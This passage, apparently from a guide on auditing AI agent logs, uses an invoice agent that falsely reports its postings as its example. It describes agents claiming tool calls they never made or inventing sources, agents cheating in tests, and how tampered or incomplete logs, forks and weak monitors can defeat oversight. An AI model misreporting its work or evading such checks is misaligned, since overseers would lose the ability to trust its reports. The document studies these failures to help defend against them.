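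How long to keep the log depends on how late problems are discovered. A supplier might wait a month or two before complaining about an unpaid invoice. Anthropic's July search for breaches that had begun in April would have missed some if the company had kept its records for only 30 days. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others. The invoice company could keep full arguments and results for a few months, then reduce each record to the identifiers, invoice number, amount and outcome, and keep that shorter version for as long as it keeps its accounts.

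### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, and they apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Posting supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company's agent is probably exempt from them, but accounting law still applies to the company's books.

Article 12 requires the system to be designed so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six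 months unless other law provides otherwise.

The articles don't mention tool calls or arguments, or require logs to be protected against tampering. Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the company must decide which events are relevant. A log that names each tool but omits its arguments might satisfy the article, but it would be useless for a reconciliation like the one above.

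Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

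Sharif published the current version of the log format on 19 August 2026, more than three weeks after the amendments took effect, but that version still gives the old date. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. Companies should not use it as a guide to the law.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, so it isn't a standard either. The IETF lists Sharif's first version as an individual submission that is not in any of the streams it uses to publish finished documents. The current version expires on 19 February 2027.

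## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Suppose the company pays invoice 23 twice and its auditors ask for the agent's log. The company stores that log, so an employee could edit it before handing it over. If the employee deleted the record of the timeout, the log would contain a single posting of invoice 23, and the second ledger entry would look like a clerk's mistake. Cryptography can expose such an edit, but only if somebody outside the company stored a small piece of information before the edit was made.

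### Chaining the records

A cryptographic hash function computes the kind of fingerprint described earlier. SHA-256, the usual choice for agent logs, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, which programs normally display as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current record and on the previous fingerprint:

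hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record at position i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Three records from the invoice run might give this chain, with made-up fingerprints shortened to four characters:

```
h0 = 0000                                         # fixed starting value
r1 = "post INV-22: posted"     h1 = H(h0 || r1) = 5c1e
r2 = "post INV-23: timeout"    h2 = H(h1 || r2) = a90b
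r3 = "post INV-23: posted"     h3 = H(h2 || r3) = 77d2
```

If the employee changes "timeout" to "rejected" in record 2, an auditor who recomputes h2 gets 3f48 instead of the stored a90b. If the employee also replaces the stored value with 3f48, record 3 fails the check because the harness computed h3 from a90b.

The employee can get around this by deleting record 2 and recomputing everything after it:

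```
r1 = "post INV-22: posted"     h1 = H(h0 || r1) = 5c1e
r3 = "post INV-23: posted"     h2 = H(h1 || r3) = e614
```

Both fingerprints are correct for this file. An auditor who has nothing else can't tell it from an honest log of two postings.

*halo-record*, an open-source package released in 2026, builds chains like this for AI agents. It puts the previous record's fingerprint inside each new record, using 64 zeros for the first one. It then converts the record to a standard layout and applies SHA-256 to get the new fingerprint. Without the standard layout, two programs could write the same data with different spacing and get different fingerprints. Anyone can recompute the chain, because SHA-256 needs no secret key.

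On its own, a chain exposes accidental damage and careless edits, but it doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file. According to the package's documentation, a chain that the operator keeps proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, but not that none is missing. In Brian Kuan's *Show HN*, the forum thread presenting the package, readers rightly asked why an operator who can delete a bad day's entries and recompute the chain couldn't edit an entry in the same way.

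The chain also doesn't protect its last entry, because no later fingerprint depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the last entry each time. These results assume the attacker leaves the other fingerprints alone. The chain caught none of the ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, because each version is valid by itself.

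Chaining can also conflict with the duty to erase personal data, since removing a supplier's details from a record changes the record's fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, avoids this by building the chain from fingerprints of the sensitive data. The operator can then erase the data without invalidating the chain.

### Adding a witness

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. After the third posting, the harness would send the witness (3, 77d2). The auditors later recompute the chain from the company's file and compare the result with what the witness stored. The shortened file gives (2, e614), so they know somebody changed it. Adding an invented record would bring the count back to three, but the fingerprint would still not match.

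The witness for *halo-record* receives only these two values, so it learns nothing about the company's suppliers. Who runs the witness matters more than its design. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a witness run by an agent's vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness service, but he agreed when a reader of the forum thread objected that no well-known organisation was hosting one. The invoice company could ask its audit firm to store the values, which would take little more than a daily email.

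The witness protects only the entries it has a fingerprint for. If the harness reports once, at the end of the night, an attacker who takes over the machine at 3 a.m. can rewrite every entry since the run began. If the harness reports after every ten calls, the attacker can rewrite at most ten entries. The customer should also agree on a reporting schedule with the vendor, so that a missed report serves as a warning.

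Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a shared log that many independent computers maintain, as their witness. Their recorder published a fingerprint after every 100 entries, and the full system caught all the tampering, including the forks. They estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee network, based on measured usage and assumed prices. The main advantage of a blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute don't need to have chosen a witness together beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a simpler service may be cheaper and just as good for a company and an auditor who already work together.

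### The precedent of website certificates

Public logs of this kind already exist for website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a website, and an impostor who obtains a false one can pose as that site. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes a scheme for recording certificates in public logs that anyone can monitor. Anyone with a log's signed promise to include a certificate can later demand proof that the log contains it.

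The logs use Merkle trees, which combine the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. An auditor needs only about log₂ n fingerprints to check that an entry is in a log of n entries, or about 20 for a million entries. The tree also provides a short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. People can compare roots to detect whether a log has shown them different contents, as an earlier draft by Laurie explains.

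Agent logs lack the public scrutiny and enforcement that make this scheme effective. Website owners can search the public logs for certificates they never requested, but a supplier can't search a company's private log. Major browsers also reject certificates without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an impostor, whereas an unlogged invoice posting still moves money. The company could copy the browsers' rule by having its ledger reject any posting without proof of a log entry.

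### Actions that nobody recorded

Even an independent witness can't reveal an action that was never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval, which its operator leaves out of the log. The entries, signatures and stored fingerprints are identical in both histories, so any check that uses only these must give the same result for both. Such a check therefore can't establish that every email had approval.

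In Zhao's worked example, a signed, chained log lists three emails and passes every cryptographic check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record doesn't establish who sent the extra email, because a person may have used the agent's account. If the record of approvals is complete, one authenticated email without approval is enough to refute the claim that a person approves every email. Confirming the claim requires evidence that covers every email, such as the log of a gateway that the agent can't bypass.

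Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem with a real coding harness, aider. They added a hash chain to its log and then made aider record false information. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check, since nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

A log can also omit things unintentionally. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects them all and prompts it to send one, but logs neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor could not see from the log that the model had attempted them.

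Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they kept a second log, outside the harness, of the traffic between harness and model. In a test on new runs, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The invoice company already has a second record in its ledger, so checking the log against it every morning will probably reveal more than a hash chain would.

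### Signed receipts

Receipts deal with a different problem, a model that claims a tool call it never made. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that checks such claims in five steps:

1. The model requests a tool call.
2. The harness runs it and writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as a sender's name.
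3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, it labels each claim as tool output, inference or another category, and cites a receipt.
5. A checking program looks up the cited receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

If the invoice agent falsely claims to have posted invoice 31, it has no receipt to cite, and it can't forge one without the key. The method partly depends on the model including the labels, which models left out in 8 to 15% of responses. When the labels are missing, the program treats every claim in the response as unsupported.

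Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 scenarios for each kind of error, and 600 were clean. The system detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and took about 12 milliseconds per response.

| Planted error | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated call | The answer cites a call that doesn't exist | 94.2% |
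| False absence | The tool returned results, but the answer reports none | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | The answer changes a name or a price | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Three emails become five | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | "Alice is worried", when no email says so | 82.3% |
| Invented source | The answer cites a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These figures are inconsistent. All six groups are the same size, so the overall rate should be their average, which is about 87%. Basu's four language groups are also equal in size, and their results do average 91%, although both breakdowns cover the same 1,200 errors. The 94.2% is also odd, because a simple lookup should catch every reference to a nonexistent call, and Basu doesn't explain the misses.

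Even if the reported rates are right, most alarms could be false in practice. If one response in 100 contains an error, a program that catches 91% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct responses would raise about four false alarms for every real one.

The planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, as Basu acknowledges. A model that invents a posting for invoice 31 might cite the genuine receipt for invoice 30. The program can detect the mismatch only if the harness saved the invoice number among the key facts. The total in the agent's summary is even harder to check, because no single receipt contains it, and counting the posting receipts gives the same misleading 40 as counting the calls did.

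Basu's signature has a gap too. The paper gives this formula:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, identifier | tool name | input fingerprint | output fingerprint | time)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret key with a hash. Basu writes that the signature protects the receipt's fields and that changing the result count would invalidate it, but the formula includes neither the result count nor the extracted facts. If the program follows the formula, anyone who can edit the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still verify. The checking program compares the model's claims with those unprotected fields. An auditor who has the raw output can check it against the signed fingerprint and count again, but signing the whole receipt would be simpler. The receipts also aren't linked to one another, so somebody could delete one without causing any check to fail,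 which a hash chain with a witness would fix.

Signing a wrong tool result doesn't correct it. The first attempt to post invoice 23 would have a valid receipt for a timeout, even though the ledger had saved the entry. A receipt also can't show that a source supports a claim unless it binds the claim to a particular passage.

### Who can check a signature

HMAC uses the same key to create and check signatures. The company's auditors need the key to check a receipt, but with it they could also forge one. If they leave the checking to the company, they have to trust its answer. A shared key is therefore enough for a company to catch its own model's false claims, but not to convince an outsider who distrusts the company.

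Public-key signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The harness signs each receipt with a private key, and anyone, including the auditors or a supplier, can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to forge one. The company also can't easily disown a receipt it has handed over, unless it claims that someone stole the private key.

The company can still sign a false receipt, because it holds the private key. A receipt would be more convincing if the ledger's provider signed each reply with its own key, as the website did in the experiment with 78 agents described earlier. The company then could not forge a "posted" reply, although it could still withhold a genuine one.

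### Proving that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It then proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the weights, x the prompt and r the random seed used to choose words.

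In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues justify such proofs by noting that a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the customer expects. A proof would expose the switch without revealing the provider's weights. An auditor could also use one to determine whether the model wrote a particular tool call or the operator added it to the log afterwards.

Basu objects that a model can run correctly and still produce a false statement. A proof for the invoice agent would confirm that the model wrote "40 invoices posted", not that the invoices were posted. The tools' replies are part of the prompt, and the proof doesn't check whether they are genuine.

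Basu's other objection is that proving takes too long, which the paper put at minutes per query when it appeared in March 2026. This objection is weaker now. Some of the figures then in circulation were projections. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, based on tests of smaller components.

*Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reports a proof that a model with 32 billion parameters processed 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). Producing the proof took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core.

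However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. The provider must also run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time.

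FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles roughly 111 tokens per second on one high-end processor for a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are used for each token. By default, though, each proof checks only one output token and covers at most 1,024 tokens of text.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), also from November, is aimed at commercial services. It tests whether the provider used the weights it committed to by checking 123 randomly chosen columns of data derived from them. If the weights don't match, each column passes with a probability of at most 0.55, so the chance that all of them pass is at most

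0.55¹²³ ≈ 2⁻¹⁰⁶

which is negligible. The system needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 3.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion.

The longest transcript that Solberg tested, at 16,384 tokens, took 398 seconds to prove, and a night of 40 invoices could easily produce a longer one. Chaining the night's 50 or so log entries would take less than 3 milliseconds, at the 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder.

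## Reading the log: rules, AI judges and people

An unaltered log is useful only if the company reviews it. The company can have a program check the log against fixed rules, ask a language model to judge it, or have people read it.

### What each review costs

The invoice agent makes about 50 calls a night, so three months of logs contain about 4,500. Suppose each call and its reply take up 200 tokens, a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and a clerk who costs $40 an hour needs 30 seconds per call. These figures are round, but the differences they produce are large.

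| Review | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Two days to write and test them, then under a second to run them | $640, once |
| AI judge, one night at a time | 1.1 million tokens read, 45,000 written | $3 |
| AI judge, one call at a time | 9 million tokens read, 450,000 written | $23 |
| People, every call | 37.5 hours | $1,500 |
| People, 18 random nights | 7.5 hours | $300 |

The AI figures include the instructions and context that the harness must resend with every request. Even at ten times the price, a model would be much cheaper than a clerk.

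Most of the effort in using rules goes into writing them, because they take almost no time to run. Gurram found that a simple rule-based monitor took 7 millionths of a second per run, while the agent's own model took 3.6 seconds.

Other agents leave much longer logs. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 15 hours to read 300,000 tokens.

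### Rules about the order of calls

Some mistakes are visible only in the order of the calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks traces with rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G(p) means p holds at every call in the trace, and F(p) means p holds at the current call or a later one. For example, the rule G(search → F cite) requires a citation at some point after every search.

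A rule for the invoice agent could be:

for every invoice i:  G( timeout(i) → X( ¬post(i) W lookup(i) ) )

Here timeout(i) means that a posting of invoice i timed out, X means "from the next call on", and W means "until, if ever". So after a timeout, the agent must look the invoice up in the ledger before posting it again. The checking program substitutes each invoice number for i in turn. Invoice 23 breaks the rule because the agent posted it again without looking it up first.

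Invoice 31 passes because no posting of it timed out. To catch that mistake, the company needs a second rule, F(post(i)), which requires the agent to post every open invoice at some point.

The harness can enforce the timeout rule during the run by blocking the second posting of invoice 23 before it reaches the ledger. It can't enforce F(post(i)) this way, because the agent might still post the invoice later. Elkoussy and Perez check rules like that after the run.

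They also combine the results into a compliance score:

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

The score depends heavily on how the company writes the rules. If it writes its two rules once each, with equal weight, the night of the double posting breaks both and scores 0. If it writes them separately for each of the 40 invoices, the same night breaks two of 80 rules and scores 0.975. The finance team should ignore the score and read the list of broken rules, which the software also reports.

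Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, the longest of which required 50 calls. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Without enforcement, average compliance ranged from 0.596 to 0.909. In another setting, the harness blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance then rose for five of the seven models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.596 to 0.867. It fell slightly for the two models that had complied best without enforcement. Answer accuracy rose by only 1.9 points on average.

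A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, produced the lowest compliance for three models according to the results table, although the text says four. Ending a run can also cause harm. If the harness stops the invoice agent after 22 postings, the other 18 suppliers have to wait for payment.

A model can follow the procedure and get the answer wrong, or the reverse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-best compliance score but answered 43.3% correctly. Rules about order therefore can't replace checking the ledger.

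Elkoussy and Perez also wrote a content rule requiring every identifier, file path and number in the final answer to appear in some tool's output. They applied it to 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about software repositories, and compared it with an AI judge that had the full trace. The rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%. Their verdicts matched on 77.6% of runs, which is hardly more than expected by chance, since both rejected most answers.

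The rule is lenient partly because an answer that names nothing passes automatically. When the researchers told the agents to rely only on retrieved evidence, the larger models passed more often, mostly by refusing to answer. The invoice agent's false summary could also pass, because its "40 invoices" matches the 40 rows the tool returned when the agent listed the open invoices.

In a company, somebody who knows the work has to write the rules, and Elkoussy and Perez did not study what happens when that person makes a mistake. The larger problem is that the person has to foresee what can go wrong, and a company that has never seen a timeout probably has no rule for one.

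### Checking tools, arguments, state and answer

Gurram's automatic checker, the validator, doesn't need a separate rule for each way a run can fail, because it compares the run with a known correct result. The run has to pass all four of the tests mentioned earlier:

correct = T ∧ P ∧ S ∧ A

- T (tools): the agent ran every required tool, in the required order if there is one.
- P (parameters): the arguments that the tools received match the request.
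- S (state): the successful writes are exactly the required ones, counting repeats.
- A (answer): the answer contains every required value, and every value it mentions comes from the right tool result or the request.

P uses the executed arguments, so it fails a run if other software changed the city after the model wrote the right one. A ignores the results of wrong calls, so an agent that looks up Manchester and accurately reports Manchester's temperature still fails if the user asked about London.

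The invoice run would fail T because of invoice 31. To apply S to invoice 23, the company has to count ledger entries instead of successful calls, because the first posting timed out.

The validator uses no language model, but it needs the correct results. Gurram got them by replaying calls through the simulated tools, which reproduced all 10,396 stored results that the replay covered. The solutions that came with the tasks contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, for example by naming a different product, so Gurram derived the expected calls from the request instead. A company that writes a checker should test the checker's answers as well as the agent's.

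### What AI judges and annotators missed

Many evaluations compare only the agent's final answer with a reference text. In Gurram's tasks, the reference texts described the task but didn't give the answer, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A word-matching heuristic accepted any answer that contained one of the reference's first few longer words, so an invented forecast for Mumbai could pass.

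Gurram scored the same runs with this heuristic, with the validator, and with a majority vote of three AI judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash). The table shows the share of runs that each method marked correct for four of the models, with 306 runs per model.

| Model | Validator | Word matching | Three AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
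| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tools in 94% of these runs. It still scored respectably on word matching, and the judges rated it slightly above GPT-4o-mini.

The choice of method also changes how much harm Gurram's planted wrong arguments seem to do. The error rate rose by 22.0 points when measured by the validator and by 2.5 points when measured by the judges' majority vote, although the smaller rise is compatible with no effect. It fell by 3.2 points when measured by word matching.

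The judges had only the task description and the agent's answer. If the harness swaps London for Manchester, the agent may report Manchester's temperature as London's, and a judge without the correct tool result can't tell. The judges also marked 67.2% of the answers wrong before anyone had planted an error, which left few that could change from right to wrong.

People made the same mistakes when they had the same information. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed unanimously on 91. The validator could score 85 of those runs, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. When Gurram compared these 18 with the correct tool results, the validator was right in 16 cases, the annotators in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and only described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had correctly refused, for instance because a calendar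 slot was already taken, and the annotators had marked the refusal as wrong.

Close agreement among the annotators therefore hid a shared error. *Transect* (2026), which describes software for reviewing long agent runs, likewise warns that an AI judge's verdict isn't necessarily correct just because other models agree with it or the same model gives it consistently.

Gurram's judges are old models. A current one would probably reason better about the same text, but it still couldn't determine London's temperature from the words "weather analysis". Judges can perform well when they are given the correct answer. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data, an AI judge given the correct answer agreed with human auditors on 93.11% of 450 cases. The auditors, who didn't know the judge's verdicts, rejected 22 of the 225 answers it had accepted, nearly one in ten. The two studies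 used different tasks and judges, so the gap between their results doesn't precisely measure how much a correct answer helps. Still, a company that asks a model to review the invoice run should give it the list of open invoices and the ledger export along with the trace.

### A monitor that did no better than chance

Gurram's monitor checked runs as they happened and withheld the answer if a tool failed twice or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 53.7% to 32.0%, according to an AI judge. Withholding a third of the answers at random would have lowered the share to 35.7%, so the monitor did only 3.7 percentage points better than chance.

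The monitor did worse when judged by the validator. On the tasks that the validator could score, the monitor withheld 186 answers. An unmonitored run of the same model had got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 or so expected if the tasks had been picked at random. Some of that difference may come from variation between the two runs, but these figures give no evidence that the monitor could recognise a wrong answer.

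The rule about numbers did badly partly because it also flagged list numbers and parts of dates. The rule about tool failures can't detect a wrong city or patient, because a call with the wrong value still runs normally. It fired on 3.2% of runs with a planted argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

Any company that tests a monitor should make the same comparison. If the monitor holds back a quarter of the agent's postings for a clerk to check, it will stop about a quarter of the bad ones even if it picks them at random.

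### Finding the faulty step

After a failure, a reviewer also needs to know where it began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing this by hand prohibitively expensive and inconsistent, so researchers have tried using models instead.

Two benchmarks from 2025 showed how difficult it was to find errors in agent logs. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in 148 traces. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Who&When tests whether a method can find the decisive mistake in failed runs by groups of agents. The methods in its original paper found the right step in 25.5% of runs in one half of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

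Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 whole TRAIL traces. On research tasks, 14.6% of the errors it reported had both the right location and the right type. On longer coding tasks, only 1.4% did, and more than a fifth of the traces were too long for the model to read. When the same model judged each step separately and also answered general questions about the run, the figures rose to 61.6% for research tasks and 63.8% for coding tasks.

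Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and they were testing their own system. Their measure is the share of reported errors that were correct, so it doesn't show how much the system misses. A reviewer that reports one obvious error and overlooks ten others gets a perfect score. TRAIL's labels are also inconsistent. When an agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed arguments, the annotators blamed the tool's step in some cases and the model's step in others.

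Checking each step separately can miss problems that span several steps. In one of Madvil and colleagues' examples, people had marked four problems in a run. Checks on single steps found two but missed a poor search strategy and a series of wasteful repeated calls. The invoice run has the same difficulty, because each of its 40 posting calls looks correct on its own.

Other recent systems also do better when they narrow down what the judge reads. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first filters out irrelevant parts of the trace, and its best combination named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. On a different set of tests, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) raised accuracy from 25.69% to 34.11% by collecting evidence for each suspected error. On coding tasks that averaged 120 steps, it found the critical step 24.41% of the time, which is far better than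 chance but means that a reviewer who relied on it would usually start at the wrong step.

A method can score high at locating an agent's failure without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of customer-service runs, it was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tested. Most of those agents had stopped before finishing, and the convention is to label such a failure at the point where the agent gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step that demonstrably made success impossible, and on failures of that kind the rule did little better than guessing.

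Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this sort. Some published systems beat such rules by a wide margin. In one half of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, and the best published method reaches 51.6%. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids doubtful labels in another way, by replaying a successful run up to a chosen point and then planting an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the mistake is known. However, planted mistakes may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

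Invoice 31 has no faulty step for a judge to find, and asking which call went wrong invites the judge to pick one anyway.

AI judges can struggle even to tell whether such a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked a model with 24 billion parameters to judge 660 customer-service runs, and it called 99% of them failures. Its confidence didn't separate good runs from bad ones. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as an abandoned one. A larger or newer judge might do better, but it would have the same problem if it had only the transcript.

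### Tools that read every run

The best argument for AI review is that it can cover every run. Anthropic had to search 141,006 runs to find the six that had reached real systems. At one minute per run, a person would have needed 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Many agent transcripts take far longer than a minute to read. A model can also detect problems nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent treating an automated reply as permission.

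Several organisations now publish tools or methods for reading agent logs. One tool, Transluce's Docent, analyses a whole collection of runs. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, it combines database queries with a model's reading of individual transcripts, and its report cites the runs behind each claim. A user might ask it to check every transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist, then group the results. Transluce also lets users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the AI judge, and record their own verdicts on particular runs.

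AISI has released Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for the same purpose. In *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, AISI explains that transcripts can show why an agent failed as well as how often. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it used AI-assisted reading to find agents that cheated in its tests. Investigators also used AI to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack.

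Citations let a reviewer check a reported problem quickly by opening the cited run. They don't help with problems the model overlooked, because those have no citation.

False alarms limit these tools as well. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that measures how far an agent's internal activity departs from that of successful runs. It ranked runs better than transcript length or wording did, but it requires access to the model's internals. They set it to flag 10% of good runs. At that setting, a quarter of its alerts are real if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are real if 1% fail, so a person would read about 16 good runs for every bad one. They recommend using it to decide which runs people read first. They also want the alerts kept in the audit trail, because an operator could otherwise use the detector to find failed runs and remove them without anyone noticing.

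### What people should read

If people read only the runs that a model flags, nobody learns what the model misses. The company should also have them read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, includes a check of this kind. Its researchers checked a random 20% of their AI judges' results and confirmed 261 of the 272. However, they compared each result with the judge's recorded verdict, and a reviewer who knows the verdict may be inclined to agree with it. The auditors in *LongDS-Bench* worked without seeing the verdicts, which is safer and takes hardly any more work.

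The company should sample whole nights. If a clerk reads a random 20% of the 4,500 calls, the chance that the sample includes both postings of invoice 23 is only

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

and either one alone looks normal. If the clerk reads 18 of the 90 nights in full, the chance of getting the night with the duplicate is 20%. A sample that size is still small. Eighteen clean nights leave room for a fault on about one night in seven.

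Like an AI judge, the clerk also needs the ledger export and the harness's list of open invoices.

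## Requiring citations and checking them against the log

The agent claims in its summary that it used the central bank's exchange rate. The clerk can't check this against the ledger export or the list of open invoices, because the rate came from outside the company. To make the claim checkable, the company has to tell the agent in advance to cite its sources in a form that a program can compare with the log.

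### What to ask for

For each claim, the agent's output should give the source's web address, the exact supporting passage, the time of retrieval and the identifier of the tool call that fetched the passage. The address alone is not enough, because the page may be long and may later change. With the identifier, a reviewer can find the call in the log and read the page's text as it was when the agent fetched it.

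An instruction for the invoice agent might read:

```
For every fact in your summary that comes from outside our own systems:
- Open the source page before you use the fact. A search result is not enough.
- Copy the exact words or figures that support it.
- Give the identifier of the tool result that contains them.
  Use only identifiers you received. Never make one up.
- Claim no more than the passage says. Keep its date and conditions.
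- If you have no supporting passage, write "no source found".
```

The line about identifiers follows a prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents. The paper's search tool gives every result an identifier, and the agent has to mark each claim with the identifiers of the results that support it.

Some evidence supports the lines about opening the page and limiting the claim. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) used an AI judge to assess whether the conclusions in models' research reports went further than the cited documents. Claude Sonnet 5 materially overstated 61% of its conclusions. This fell to 44% when it was instructed to stay within the evidence, to 51% when it was given the full text of the cited documents, and to 25% with both. The researchers put the documents into the prompt, so the experiment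 doesn't show that a model told to open its sources will do so.

For the night of the double posting, the agent's citation might have looked like this:

```json
{ "claim":        "I used the central bank's rate, 0.86 euros per dollar.",
  "passage":      "1 US dollar = 0.86 euro",
  "result_id":    "call_0105-2",
  "address":      "(the central bank's exchange-rate page)",
  "retrieved_at": "02:10:48Z" }
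```

The agent writes the claim, the passage and the identifier, which here refers to the second result of call 105. The harness should add the address and the time from its own log, because a model can miscopy an address or make up a time.

Commercial tools already supply most of these fields. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, the tool returns the page's address, text and retrieval time, along with the identifier of the call. If the operator turns citations on, the model's answer also includes each cited passage and its position in the page. The tool sometimes returns a stored copy, so the text of a page retrieved at 02:10 may date from earlier. A passage cited for an exchange rate should therefore include the date printed on the page.

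### Four checks

The company can run four checks on a citation, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Check | Can a program do it? | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
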